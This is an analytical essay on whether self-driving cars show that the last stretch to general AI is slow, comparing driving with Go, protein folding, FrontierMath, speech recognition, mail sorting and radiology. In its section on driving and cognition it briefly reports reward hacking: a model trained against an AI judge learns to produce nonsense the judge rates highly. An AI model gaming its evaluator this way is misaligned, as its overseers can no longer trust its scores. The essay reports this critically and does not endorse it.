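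In the California data, Waymo's remote team helped stopped cars 161,824 times between July and September, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. That is about once every 200 miles, or once in every 25 rides. These figures suggest that remote operators step in less often than Brooks indicated in January 2026, when he wrote that they were believed to do so every few miles. However, the count may leave out requests that operators answered while the car kept moving. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so there was no visible progress toward removing the helpers.

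A remote assistance stop is a milder event than a disengagement. A test driver takes over because the car is about to do something wrong, whereas a driverless car stops because its software has detected a situation it can't handle. Dickmanns's group wanted this kind of error detection in 1995. It lets a company safely run cars that can't yet handle everything, as long as they detect the situations they can't handle, which they failed to do at the work zones and the school buses.

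The arrangement also needs enough operators on duty. On December 20, 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark light as a stop sign, and they passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from an operator. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and stopped cars blocked intersections. Human drivers would have decided for themselves when to go, but the Waymo cars that requested confirmation all depended on the same small group of operators.

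### Other operators

According to Brooks, Zoox was still running only in small areas in 2026 and was not yet fully open to the public. Tesla began a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and had reported at least seven accidents by that October. Musk said the fleet would reach 500 cars by the end of the year, then reduced the target to double its existing size. In the summer of 2026, Brooks wrote that every Tesla taxi still had a person in it or in a car following it. Brooks is one of Tesla's harshest critics, but Karpathy's view that Tesla's approach will scale better than Waymo's is still a forecast.

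Chinese companies are much further along than Tesla. Baidu started charging for rides without staff on board in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, less than two years after Waymo opened its driverless service. In October 2025, Baidu reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in a single week. Two smaller companies, Pony.ai and WeRide, also carry passengers without a driver in several cities. Companies without Google's money and engineers can therefore achieve driverless service too.

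### How long the delay was

The delay between demonstration and deployment can be as short as 6 years or longer than 40.

| First good demonstration | To 2020 (Phoenix) | To 2026 (15 metropolitan areas) | To cars that can replace a licensed driver anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 (vans on empty roads) | 34 years | 40 years | More than 40 years |
| 1995 (long motorway drives) | 25 years | 31 years | More than 31 years |
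| 2014 (Karpathy's ride in Palo Alto) | 6 years | 12 years | More than 12 years |

The last-mile claim is about the work that remains once a system can demonstrate most of the abilities it needs. People who want the delay to look long usually start in the 1980s, which is too early. The 1986 van could follow a clear road. The cars of 1995 could drive on motorways, but they could not turn at a junction, obey a traffic light or give way to a pedestrian, and one of them could not control its own speed. They lacked whole abilities, like Birch without a memory. The demonstrations that fit the claim came later, somewhere between Google's ten routes and Karpathy's ride.

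The end date depends on the milestone chosen. If the milestone is a company first relying on the technology, the date is 2020, in Phoenix, although the service covered only a few suburbs. The 2026 service is large enough to matter to the cities it serves, but Waymo had just withdrawn it from freeways. The standard comparable to general intelligence is a car that can go wherever and whenever a licensed driver can. Nobody offers one, so by that standard the delay is at least 12 years and continuing.

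Twelve years is less than a third of the 40 years since the first automatic drives, but the later years account for most of Google's and Waymo's spending. A court filing put Google's spending on the project from 2009 to 2015 at about $1.1 billion, and Kelly estimates that Waymo has spent about $25 billion in total so far. On those figures, about 96% of the money was spent after the company's cars had impressed Karpathy and carried a blind man through Austin. This is the best support from the history of self-driving cars for the claim that the last part takes most of the effort. The measure is imperfect because the later billions also paid for thousands of cars and the staff who run the service, and Waymo does not publish how much it spent on making the cars drive better.

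## Other fields where machines approached or passed human performance

The second premise of the last-mile argument is about comparable efforts in general, so it needs testing on fields other than driving, including some where progress was fast. For each field, the useful questions are when machines first came close to human performance, when people began relying on them without a person doing or checking the work, and what took up the time in between.

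### Go

In 2013, a leading program for the board game Go still needed a four-stone head start to beat a former professional champion. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none without a head start. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017, 19 months after its first win over a professional, it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, by three games to none.

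A demonstration match in Go already tests a program under the conditions of real use, because the opponent can play any legal move and nobody corrects the program's choices. The developers spent the 19 months on more and better training, mostly by having the program play itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

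Yet Go programs also turned out to have a long tail of rare failures. In February 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, a free program that was stronger than any professional. He used a weakness that another program had found by playing KataGo more than a million times: KataGo could miss that an opponent was about to capture a large ring of its stones. Researchers then trained Go programs to defend against such attacks, but new attacks still beat them. No human champion has a flaw that lets an amateur win 14 games in 15, so by this standard Go programs still had a gap to close.

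### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists used to spend months or years determining one shape by experiment. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and measures roughly how much of the predicted chain lies close to its true position. Biologists treat a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result.

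DeepMind's AlphaFold had a median score of just under 60 on the hardest proteins at CASP13 in 2018, well above anything before it. Its successor scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92 overall at CASP14 in 2020. DeepMind released the program in July 2021 and predictions for about 200 million proteins a year later.

DeepMind redesigned AlphaFold in the two years between the contests. The first version predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids and then searched for a shape that fitted them, while the second used one network to produce the shape directly. An estimate of the remaining work made in 2018, based on how hard it was to make small improvements to the first design, would have been wrong, as would a similar estimate based on Waymo's fourth generation.

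Biologists could quickly rely on AlphaFold because it attaches a confidence score to each part of a prediction, so they know which parts to check. The CASP structure-prediction contest tested only part of what biologists want to know. Many proteins change shape or work in groups, and a drug company still has to test in a laboratory whether a molecule binds to its target.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

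FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of original, unpublished mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched it in November 2024 with three tiers of difficulty, the best models solved under 2%. In July 2025 it added a fourth tier of 50 problems. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, most of the people who wrote these problems were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who did up to several weeks of research and condensed the result into one question. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

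| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | About 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The last three scores come from a revised set of problems. After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected, Epoch AI used two AI models to pick out suspect problems and had mathematicians review them. In June 2026, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If all 19 errors had caused correct answers to count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored at most 62% on the original set. Some of the jump from 38% to 83% therefore probably came from repairing the test. The rest of the rise is real, and OpenAI went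 from 83.0% to 97.6% in one new generation of model.

OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and holds the problems and solutions for part of it, which invites suspicion. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to and 55% of those it did not. With only 48 problems, the difference could be chance, but it is somewhat reassuring because leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

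### Whether a saturated benchmark is a finished last stretch

In September 2026 Epoch called Tier 4 saturated because AI models had by then solved every problem at least once. That standard pools the attempts of all models over 14 months, which makes it a very generous form of pass@k, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Astra alone scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch keeps private. One failure in 41 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 11%, so the test is too small to show whether Astra's reliability on such problems is 90% or 99%.

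Models can also get the right answer to a problem without doing the mathematics its author had in mind. Jay Pantone of Marquette University, who wrote the last problem to be solved, said that AI had usually found numerical shortcuts, but that this time its solution was close to his own.

Epoch AI had already prepared a harder test, described in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). It consists of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and it gets $300 of computing and 72 hours per problem. Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none.

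Epoch then gave Astra more money and more attempts, outside the rules of the benchmark. Astra solved three more problems, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. It succeeded in every attempt on the two problems it had solved before and in some attempts on the three new ones. The 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. More attempts therefore helped only on a few problems near the edge of Astra's ability, and the same pattern appears in repeated runs on METR's tasks.

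The 68 problems test for ability beyond human level, since every mathematician who had worked on them had also failed. This weakens the result as evidence that the last-mile barrier had only moved. Requiring proofs in Lean makes the test harder still. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

The better objection to treating Tier 4 as finished is that it doesn't test whether a system can choose a question worth weeks of work. The problem writers chose each question, knew that it had an answer and made the answer checkable. On questions of this kind, Astra is past human level, because no single mathematician could answer 40 of them from so many branches of mathematics.

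### Speech recognition

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its software had reached human parity at transcribing Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The software got 5.9% of the words wrong, the same as the professional transcribers Microsoft used for comparison. In March 2017 IBM had people transcribe the same recordings with more care and measured their error rate at 5.1%, so software now needed a lower error rate to match people. Microsoft's software reached 5.1% that August.

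On that test, the last stretch took ten months. IBM also compared people with its software on a second collection, of calls between friends and relatives. Relatives who interrupt each other are harder to follow than strangers discussing a set topic. People got 6.8% of the words wrong, and IBM's software got 10.3% wrong.

Outside such collections, errors were much more common. In 2020 researchers at Stanford tested speech recognition from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The systems got 19% of the words wrong for white speakers and 35% for black speakers. Rare words, accents and background noise form a long tail much like the one in driving. Newer systems made far fewer errors but also made a new kind. In a 2024 study of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases that nobody had said. These are usually harder for a reader to spot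 than garbled words because they look like ordinary text.

People relied on speech recognition for dictation, voice commands and automatic captions before 2016, although it was then well short of human parity. Users could correct the errors they saw on the screen. For court records and patients' notes, where an error may go unnoticed until it matters, people began relying on the software without a human check later or not at all. There is therefore no single date when the last stretch ended for speech recognition.

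### Postal addresses

The United States Postal Service uses machines to read addresses on mail, and sends an image of each address they can't read to a person who types in the missing part. The first of these remote encoding centres opened in Salt Lake City in 1994. The Salt Lake Tribune reported at the time that the centre was expected to last ten years, according to the newspaper's 2016 article *The first and last of its kind*. By 1997 there were 55 centres, and their staff processed 19 billion images that year.

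| | 1997 | 2015 | April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share the machines could read | Under half of addresses | 99% of letters, about 80% of packages | About 99% of addresses |
| Images that people processed in a year | 19 billion | 2 billion | About 840 million |
| Centres open | 55 | 1 | 1 |

The figures for 2024 come from USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024), and the annual total follows from the 2.3 million images the remaining centre received each day. In an undated WRAL report on one centre's closure, officials said the machines could read virtually all addresses and had made human help unnecessary. They were nearly right, since 54 centres closed, but the one in Salt Lake City was hiring in 2016 and turned 30 in 2024.

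Machines took about two decades to go from reading under half of the mail to reading 99%, and the Postal Service was still quoting 99% nine years later. The number of images that people had to read kept falling, partly because fewer letters were written by hand. Engineers seem to have been unable to reach 99.9%, but the Postal Service also had little reason to try. The centre where staff read the images employed about 730 people, out of a workforce of more than 600,000. Reaching 99.9% would cut the unread mail by 90% and save at most about 660 jobs.

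The arrangement worked at every stage because a machine that can't read an address usually detects the problem, a person can then read it in little more than a second, and a misread address only delays a letter. The Postal Service could therefore use machines that failed on more than half of the mail, and it could get most of the benefit of automation without machines that read every address.

### Radiology

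Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would be better within five to ten years at their job of interpreting X-rays and other medical images. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study for why AI won't replace human workers* revisited the forecast in February 2026, near the end of that period.

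An economist told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10% over the previous ten years. In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 posts, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Fortune also reported that the average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

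These figures don't prove that the last gaps take a long time to close, though they are often cited as proof. Hinton later said that he had meant only image analysis, and he was close to right about that. About three-quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices in the United States are for radiology, and Knowable Magazine concludes that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. That conclusion rests mostly on specific findings in specific kinds of scan, though, while a radiologist has to notice anything that might be wrong.

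Several factors would keep radiologists busy even if software read images perfectly. The number of training places limits the number of new radiologists, and about 97% of those places were filled in 2025. Demand for imaging is growing as the population ages. Doctors may also order more scans if software makes each one cheaper to read.

Part of the reason for the delay is that radiologists also decide on diagnoses, examine patients and write reports. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard Hinton make the remark and at first found it compelling, later argued with his co-authors that people would keep several tasks around the image, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when they have information it lacks (Gans, *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*). The other reason was money. *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (Imaging Technology News, 2026)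 summarises a market report which found that payment rules decide which tools spread, and that hospitals buy AI to cope with a shortage of radiologists and do not plan to replace them.

A more direct measure of the last stretch is whether software may issue a report that no doctor reads. This has begun on a small scale. In 2022 a program called ChestLink received European certification to report on chest X-rays by itself when it is highly confident that they are normal, leaving the others to a radiologist. The Postal Service divided its work in the same way, but a confident mistake on an X-ray can kill a patient.

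### How long machines took to cross the human range

The cases so far start when machines were already good. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated how long machines took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than 30 years. AI Impacts gives about 50 years for chess and about 20 for the video game StarCraft, where the end point was a high professional level. In recognising objects in photographs, machines took more than 14 years to reach the level of an untrained person and another 3 to reach that of a trained one (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020)). The trained person whose score researchers usually quote was Karpathy, who practised on the photographs in 2014 and got about 5% wrong.

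These figures count against the idea that human performance is a narrow band that machines jump across. They are weaker evidence about the last part of the band, which was short where the dates are known. Go programs took about four of the 30-odd years to get from needing a four-stone head start to defeating Ke Jie. In chess, a machine first earned a master's rating in 1983, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Those 14 years were a little over a quarter of the total. On photographs, machines went from untrained to trained human performance in less than a fifth of the total time.

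However, none of these sources measures effort, which is different from elapsed time. Companies spent much more per year on Go and image recognition in the last few years than researchers had in the earlier decades, so the last part may well have taken most of the money.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow ones

The final stretch was short for Go, protein structure prediction and FrontierMath, each by its own measure, and long for speech recognition, address reading and radiology. Four features might explain the difference.

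| | Clear score | Cheap attempts | Closed world | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Protein structures | Yes | No | Nearly | Moderate |
| FrontierMath | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Speech | Yes | Yes | No | Varies |
| Addresses | Yes | Yes | No | Low |
| Radiology | Partly | No | No | High |

A clear score lets developers measure every change, and training methods can use it directly, but it doesn't guarantee a short last stretch, since speech and address reading had clear scores too. Fast attempts also mattered in Go, where a program could play millions of games in days. Protein folding lacked this advantage because laboratories had to do a great deal of work to find each correct answer. AlphaFold's team trained it on about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined over half a century. If that labour counts towards the total, the last stretch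 took a tiny share of the effort, and it was short because other people had already done the most laborious part.

The split best matches whether a field is a closed world, where the same rules and parts cover every case. Proteins consist of the same 20 amino acids everywhere, while people keep inventing names, slang and styles of handwriting. The seriousness of errors had little effect on how fast the programs improved, but a large effect on whether people had to wait for the last gains in reliability before using them. The Postal Service didn't have to wait, but a hospital usually does.

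Six cases are too few to separate the effects of four features that tend to occur together. The division into fast and slow cases also depends on the endpoint chosen, which was a score for the fast cases and a job done without people for the slow ones. Speech recognition would be a fast case if judged by its score on Switchboard, and mathematics would be a slow one if the endpoint were doing a mathematician's job without people. The last stretch for the same technology can therefore take ten months by one measure and more than ten years by another. General intelligence is closer to a job done without people than to a score, although a system can have it before any hospital or court relies on it.

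### How people pick precedents

People can support either view by choosing their example, such as driving for a long last stretch or Go for a short one. A fair test would need a list of fields drawn up before its compiler knew how they turned out, and the available lists are far from that. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* is labelled a stub and lists chess, Go, English draughts, StarCraft and detecting the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. Games dominate because they have ratings for players of every standard. They are also closed environments with clear scores, so the list leans towards fields where the last stretch is short.

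*AI Performance on Human Tasks* tried to find out when machines passed beginners, average people and experts in other fields. For some tasks, developers had tested their programs only against experts, so nobody can say when the machines passed beginners or average people. The project turned instead to the advantages that programs and people have over each other.

Unfinished cases cause a second distortion. Go has an end date, so it contributes a short, exact figure, while driving contributes only "at least 12 years". An average of the completed cases leaves out the slowest fields, including those where machines have never come close to human level. Public announcements distort the picture in the same direction, because a company that publishes one proof seldom publishes the number of problems on which its model failed. Adamczewski and Bloom created the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* partly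 because AI had solved several open problems, but these individual successes didn't amount to a systematic study of what it can do.

Samples like these can't support an estimate of how often the last part takes longest. But one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, and AlphaFold went from clearly inadequate to roughly experimental accuracy in two years. A good first demonstration therefore does not by itself imply a long final stretch. The second premise holds only if "comparable efforts" means fields like driving, speech and radiology, where conditions are open-ended and someone has to catch the errors. The argument then depends even more on the third premise, that cognition as a whole resembles those fields more than it resembles Go.

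## Whether the causes of delay in driving apply to cognition

Self-driving cars are a useful precedent for general intelligence only if whatever delayed them also delays the automation of cognitive work. People who argue about the comparison usually name five causes: engineers had to build perception and common sense, errors can kill, the software has to run on a computer in the car, every copy needs its own car, and the law and the public had to accept the cars. Nobody has removed one of these causes and measured how much sooner the cars arrived, so the evidence for each is circumstantial.

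The causes also delayed driverless cars at different stages. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes the invention of a method, innovation that turns it into products, adoption by people and firms who decide to use them, and diffusion as their use spreads through society. Building a generally intelligent system is mostly invention. A cause that held back only adoption or diffusion could explain why so few people ride in driverless cars, but it would not be evidence that the last part of general intelligence is hard to build.

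### Perception and common sense

In 1995 the best driving programs found other cars by the dark area underneath them and confused yellow lane markings with white ones. Patel suggested to Karpathy that much of the time since then went into giving cars reliable vision and enough common sense to handle slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. General training on text and images now gives language models much of this without extra work. Putting AI to work in a new field would then be like taking a finished driving system to a new city, which Patel thought was hard but would not take ten years.

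Karpathy was not sure he agreed, because nobody knows quite how much general training provides, and language models are still fallible and have many gaps. But he also suggested that a special-purpose system may be harder to build in one respect, because it isn't a by-product of something more general that a company is already training at scale. If so, driving was slow partly because it was a separate project, and that cause of delay would not apply to general models.

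Dolgov reports that a general vision-and-language model, retrained for driving, does well in normal conditions but is nowhere near reliable enough for driverless operation. This is the best evidence on what general training provides, and it suggests that general training replaces much of the work before the first good demonstration but little of the work after it. The dates also fit this. Google's car perceived its surroundings well enough to give Karpathy a perfect drive in about 2014, so poor perception can't explain most of the delay since then, which is the delay the last-mile claim is about.

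If Patel's comparison with a new city is right, models that are good at one kind of work should need little to become good at another. In mid-2026 the best agents could do about half of METR's technical tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, but the best agent matched the freelancer on only about 16% of the Remote Labor Index's projects, which include architecture, video and graphic design. That gap seems larger than the comparison implies, though it was shrinking quickly, as the Remote Labor Index rate had been 2.5% in 2025.

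### Errors that nobody can undo

*Self-driving car bets* (2023), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how he lost about a dozen bets on driverless cars. Starting in 2016, he had bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a driverless car in ten American cities by July 2023. He concluded that he had underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", and he expected to find that gap throughout machine learning. But he thought it a mistake to infer that reliability would hold back AI everywhere. Driving is unusual even among human jobs, he wrote, because most minutes are easy and the important thing is not to fail in the rare difficult ones. Software engineers can test their code and think about it before anyone uses it. When exceptional moments matter in other jobs, he argued, it is more often because there is an opportunity to seize than because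 there is a mistake to avoid.

Research is the clearest example of cognitive work that can be valuable despite frequent failure. One participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, an online discussion, pointed out that scientists make many mistakes but still produce a great deal of value through what they get right. GPT-6 Astra solved only two of the 68 Erdős problems under the benchmark's rules, but those two proofs were still worth having, whereas a car that completed two of 68 journeys would be worthless.

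Karpathy replied that production software shares the danger, and that a faulty program could do "almost unbounded" harm. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, language models and driving systems also fail in a similar way. A language model guesses the next word from its training data, and a driving system guesses what an object is and how to get around it. In both cases, people find it hard to predict when the guess will be wrong.

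Whether someone can catch an error first or reverse it afterwards matters more than the size of the harm, though Karpathy is right about the size. A company can release a new version of its software to 1% of its customers, watch for faults and withdraw it. It can't undo a leak of personal data, the deletion of a database or a payment to a fraudster. Production software is therefore like driving mainly in its security and its handling of money and records. Karpathy's own habits suggest the same, since two months after the interview agents were writing about 80% of his code while he watched.

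Learning is also slower when errors are dangerous. A language model can fail at a programming exercise thousands of times during training and improve from each failure, but a car company can't crash its cars to train their software. A participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* guessed that Tesla had fewer than a hundred records of crashes that its software had caused. It had far more records of drivers taking over, but these are a poor substitute because nervous drivers take over when nothing is wrong.

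Simulation fills part of this gap, but some faults appear only in use. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* gives the need for field trials as a major reason self-driving cars have taken so long. In one of its examples, idle Waymo cars crowded together in a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. Narayanan extends the point to AI in general in slides for a World Bank conference, arguing that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so how fast people adopt it limits how fast it improves.

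Models can improve without real-world use at work that a program can score. They went from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest problems without mathematicians having to adopt them first. Real-world use is probably still necessary where results appear only after months of dealing with other people. Suppose two companies each put an agent in charge of purchasing, and each agent waits for the other to confirm a price. Neither company would find the fault by testing its own agent. Even so, if users let it learn from their records, an AI company can collect this kind of experience faster than Waymo could, because it can put an agent in front of a million users without building anything.

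### A model small enough for a car

A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so its software runs on an onboard computer. Patel guessed that driving models have tens of millions of parameters, which fits the range of 900,000 to 118 million in Waymo's scaling study. The version of the language model Llama 3 that he mentioned in the same interview has 70 billion, about 600 times as many as the largest model in that study. Much of the recent progress in AI came from making models bigger. Companies can train driving models on more data, but they can't make them much bigger without changing the hardware in every car.

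A reader of Christiano's post estimated how much more computing power a car could carry. Tesla's chip uses about 36 watts, or 0.36 kilowatt-hours over ten hours of driving, which is under 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. Ten times the computing power would shorten the car's range by about 6%. A hundred times would shorten it by about 40%, and the chips could cost more than the car. The reader warned that the sums might be wrong, but they suggest that cars could handle one tenfold increase but not two.

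There are two reasons to doubt that the limits of the car's onboard computer were a main cause of the delay. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for a given amount of training computing, the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models, so a larger model would also have needed much more data. And if the computer were the main obstacle, a company could fill the boot of one test car with processors, whatever the cost, and show it driving anywhere in the country. No company seems to have done this.

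Most office work has no such limit, because a model that drafts a contract can run in a data centre and take an hour. Live conversation is an exception. Willison (2026) observed that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model, much older and weaker than many users assume. This may be partly because a spoken reply has to come at once. Karpathy agreed that knowledge work differs from driving, but expected that doing it on a large scale would bring its own speed requirements, since someone has to build all the computing capacity. For cognitive work, the limit is therefore mainly cost, as when Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost far more per game than a human tester.

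### A car for every copy

Each additional driverless taxi needs a vehicle, sensors, cleaning and repairs. Karpathy thought that Waymo had so few cars because they lost money, and that making them profitable would be "a slog". thezvi, who disagreed with much of Karpathy's interview, expected them to become profitable. Waymo had arranged to buy far more vehicles than it has ever run, so supply was not the obstacle.

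Sensors may have mattered more. Waymo's cars measure distances with lasers, while Tesla relies on cameras. One participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* argued that lasers made Waymo's task easier than a human driver's, while the very low resolution of Tesla's older cameras made its task harder. The results fit this explanation, but the companies also differ in their maps, service areas and how long they have been working on the problem.

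Remote staff are another cost, which Karpathy suspected was large. He said the companies hadn't removed the person but had moved them "to somewhere where you can't see them". Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives figures he didn't have. In February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week. That comes to roughly 11,800 hours of staff time a week, or less than two minutes per ride. A taxi driver averaging 25 miles per hour would need 24 minutes for the average ten-mile ride. By this estimate, about 7% of the driver's work moved to remote staff and the rest was eliminated. The figures are the company's own and leave out the people who clean and repair the cars.

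This cause hardly applies to cognitive work. Once a company has trained a model, running another copy takes only computing power, as Patel argued and Karpathy agreed. The nearest equivalent is preparing an agent for a new employer, which includes giving it access to files, setting limits on what it may do and explaining how things are done there. Like mapping a city before the first taxi arrives, the employer's preparation has to be done only once, however many copies it runs.

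### Law, insurance and the public

One participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* claimed that the barriers to wider use of driverless taxis were political and regulatory, not technological. The American record gives this little support. California was responding to technical failures when it suspended Cruise, after one of its cars dragged a woman along the street, and when it banned Waymo from freeways, after its cars repeatedly entered closed work zones.

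American politicians also took up remote operators too late for their scrutiny to explain the earlier delay in driverless cars. In February 2026, more than five years after Waymo opened its first driverless service, Senator Ed Markey sent 14 questions about remote operators to each of seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox. A later report from Senator Markey's office (2026) described the operators' role as important and little understood. Markey accused the companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" and asked federal safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that a Republican congressman, Buddy Carter, shared his concern, partly because some of Waymo's staff work in the Philippines.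 Waymo replied that its staff advise the cars but do not steer them, and that only a team based in the United States can move a stopped car.

Law more clearly caused delay in China. According to Human Progress (2026), regulators there long required about one remote operator for every three cars, partly for safety and partly because they feared job losses among millions of taxi drivers. They have since relaxed the rule. Under the old rule, Waymo would have needed 1,000 operators on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of 70.

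Karpathy expected AI to face equivalents of all these obstacles. He asked what the equivalent would be of putting a traffic cone on a Waymo, which protesters do to immobilise the cars. He also mentioned insurance, but gave no example of an insurer holding up a service. The closest parallels so far are in licensed professions. Hospitals still pay radiologists to read scans that software can also read, partly because of payment rules. But an accountant needs nobody's permission to have a model check a spreadsheet. Where the law does hold AI back, it delays people's reliance on systems that may already be able to do the work.

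### What driving did not have to deal with

Some differences make cognition harder. Karpathy pointed out to Patel that driving is only one of thousands of things people do. Waymo has spent about $25 billion on driving, by Kelly's estimate. Nobody expects every kind of work to need that much, because one model does many jobs, and an improvement in reading documents helps lawyers and accountants alike. But if each of a thousand kinds of work needed 1% of Waymo's spending for its own problems, the total would be $250 billion, ten times what Waymo has spent.

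It is unclear how much different kinds of work have in common. OpenAI's agents, working alone, succeeded about three times as often at monitoring a training run as at writing code to run finished models, although both are technical jobs at the same company. But gains have tended to spread. On the ability tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used, for example, GPT-5 matched or beat GPT-4 on all ten abilities.

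Driving also has an agreed measure of failure, the collision, while much cognitive work has no comparable measure. Two readers of Christiano's post argued over whether this matters. One said that a chip designer can measure how a change affects speed, power use and error rate, and can test each part of the chip separately. A trial lawyer who goes before a jury twice a year, this reader argued, learns little from winning or losing, because the result also depends on the judge, the jurors, the facts and the news at the time. The other replied that winning is an objective score, and that an AI could study an enormous number of past cases and rehearse in front of simulated juries.

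The reply depends on how closely the simulated jury matches a real one. According to thezvi's summary, Karpathy said that when developers use one language model to judge another during training, the model being trained tends to find nonsense such as "dhdhdhdh" that the judge rates highly, and starts to produce it. He thought fixing such examples one at a time doesn't work, because there is always another. A lawyer's AI might similarly learn arguments that win over the simulated jury but baffle a real one. In a related fault, automated judges of freelance work overrated the agents by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

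People also state their goals badly. A taxi passenger only has to name an address, but an employer who asks for "a better version of this report" has left out most of what she wants. When Karpathy was writing nanochat, a small imitation of ChatGPT, in 2025, he found that typing instructions in English took longer than going to the right place in the code and typing the first few letters for the software to complete. The models also kept trying to use a standard component where he had written his own version. thezvi had the same trouble with prose, and by the time he had worked out how to get a model to do a task, he might as well have done it himself.

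Ten minutes spent explaining a job to an agent is too long if the job takes ten minutes but trivial if it takes a week, so this problem should shrink as agents take on longer tasks. In programming it seems to have shrunk quickly, since Karpathy was coding mostly by giving instructions in English by the turn of the year. But a misunderstanding at the start of a week's work can waste the whole week. Human assistants avoid this by asking questions and learning their employer's preferences, so how long the problem lasts depends largely on progress in continual learning.

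### Whether driving itself needs general intelligence

In his 2019 post, Brooks reasoned that a system with general intelligence should be able to drive at least as well as a person. Other people have used this to argue that general intelligence isn't near, because if it were, cars would already drive themselves everywhere. Their argument also assumes that driving is one of the easier parts of general intelligence and would therefore come early.

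Christiano rejected that assumption. Evolution made people excellent at perceiving the world and reacting to it quickly, so driving could be at least as hard for a machine as engineering or science. Moravec's paradox is the observation that many skills people find effortless are hard for machines, while some that people find difficult are easy for machines. Events in 2026 support him. Within about two months of Astra solving nearly all of the hardest FrontierMath problems, which few people could attempt, Waymo's cars drove into a closed section of Route 101, which almost any driver would have avoided.

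Perhaps driving in every condition requires general intelligence. The driver in the flooded village, who works out the volunteers' paddle signals by watching the other cars, is using abilities that have little to do with steering. One participant in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* compared the computer in many Teslas to a mouse's brain, and thought that predicting what other road users will do takes at least a cat's. These comparisons depend on disputed estimates of how much computing a brain does. But if driving does require general intelligence, its long delay is part of the wait for general intelligence, and can't also be an independent precedent for how long that wait will be.

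The usual replies to the argument about dates concern hardware and investment. A system in a data centre might understand the road as well as any driver and still be unable to control a car over an unreliable connection. Far more companies also compete to build general models than to build driverless cars. One reader of Christiano's post complained that only employees of Waymo and Cruise could improve the leading American systems, and that each company worked on a single closed design. Both replies have some force, but $25 billion is a large investment, and the hardware reply doesn't cover all of the work involved in driving.

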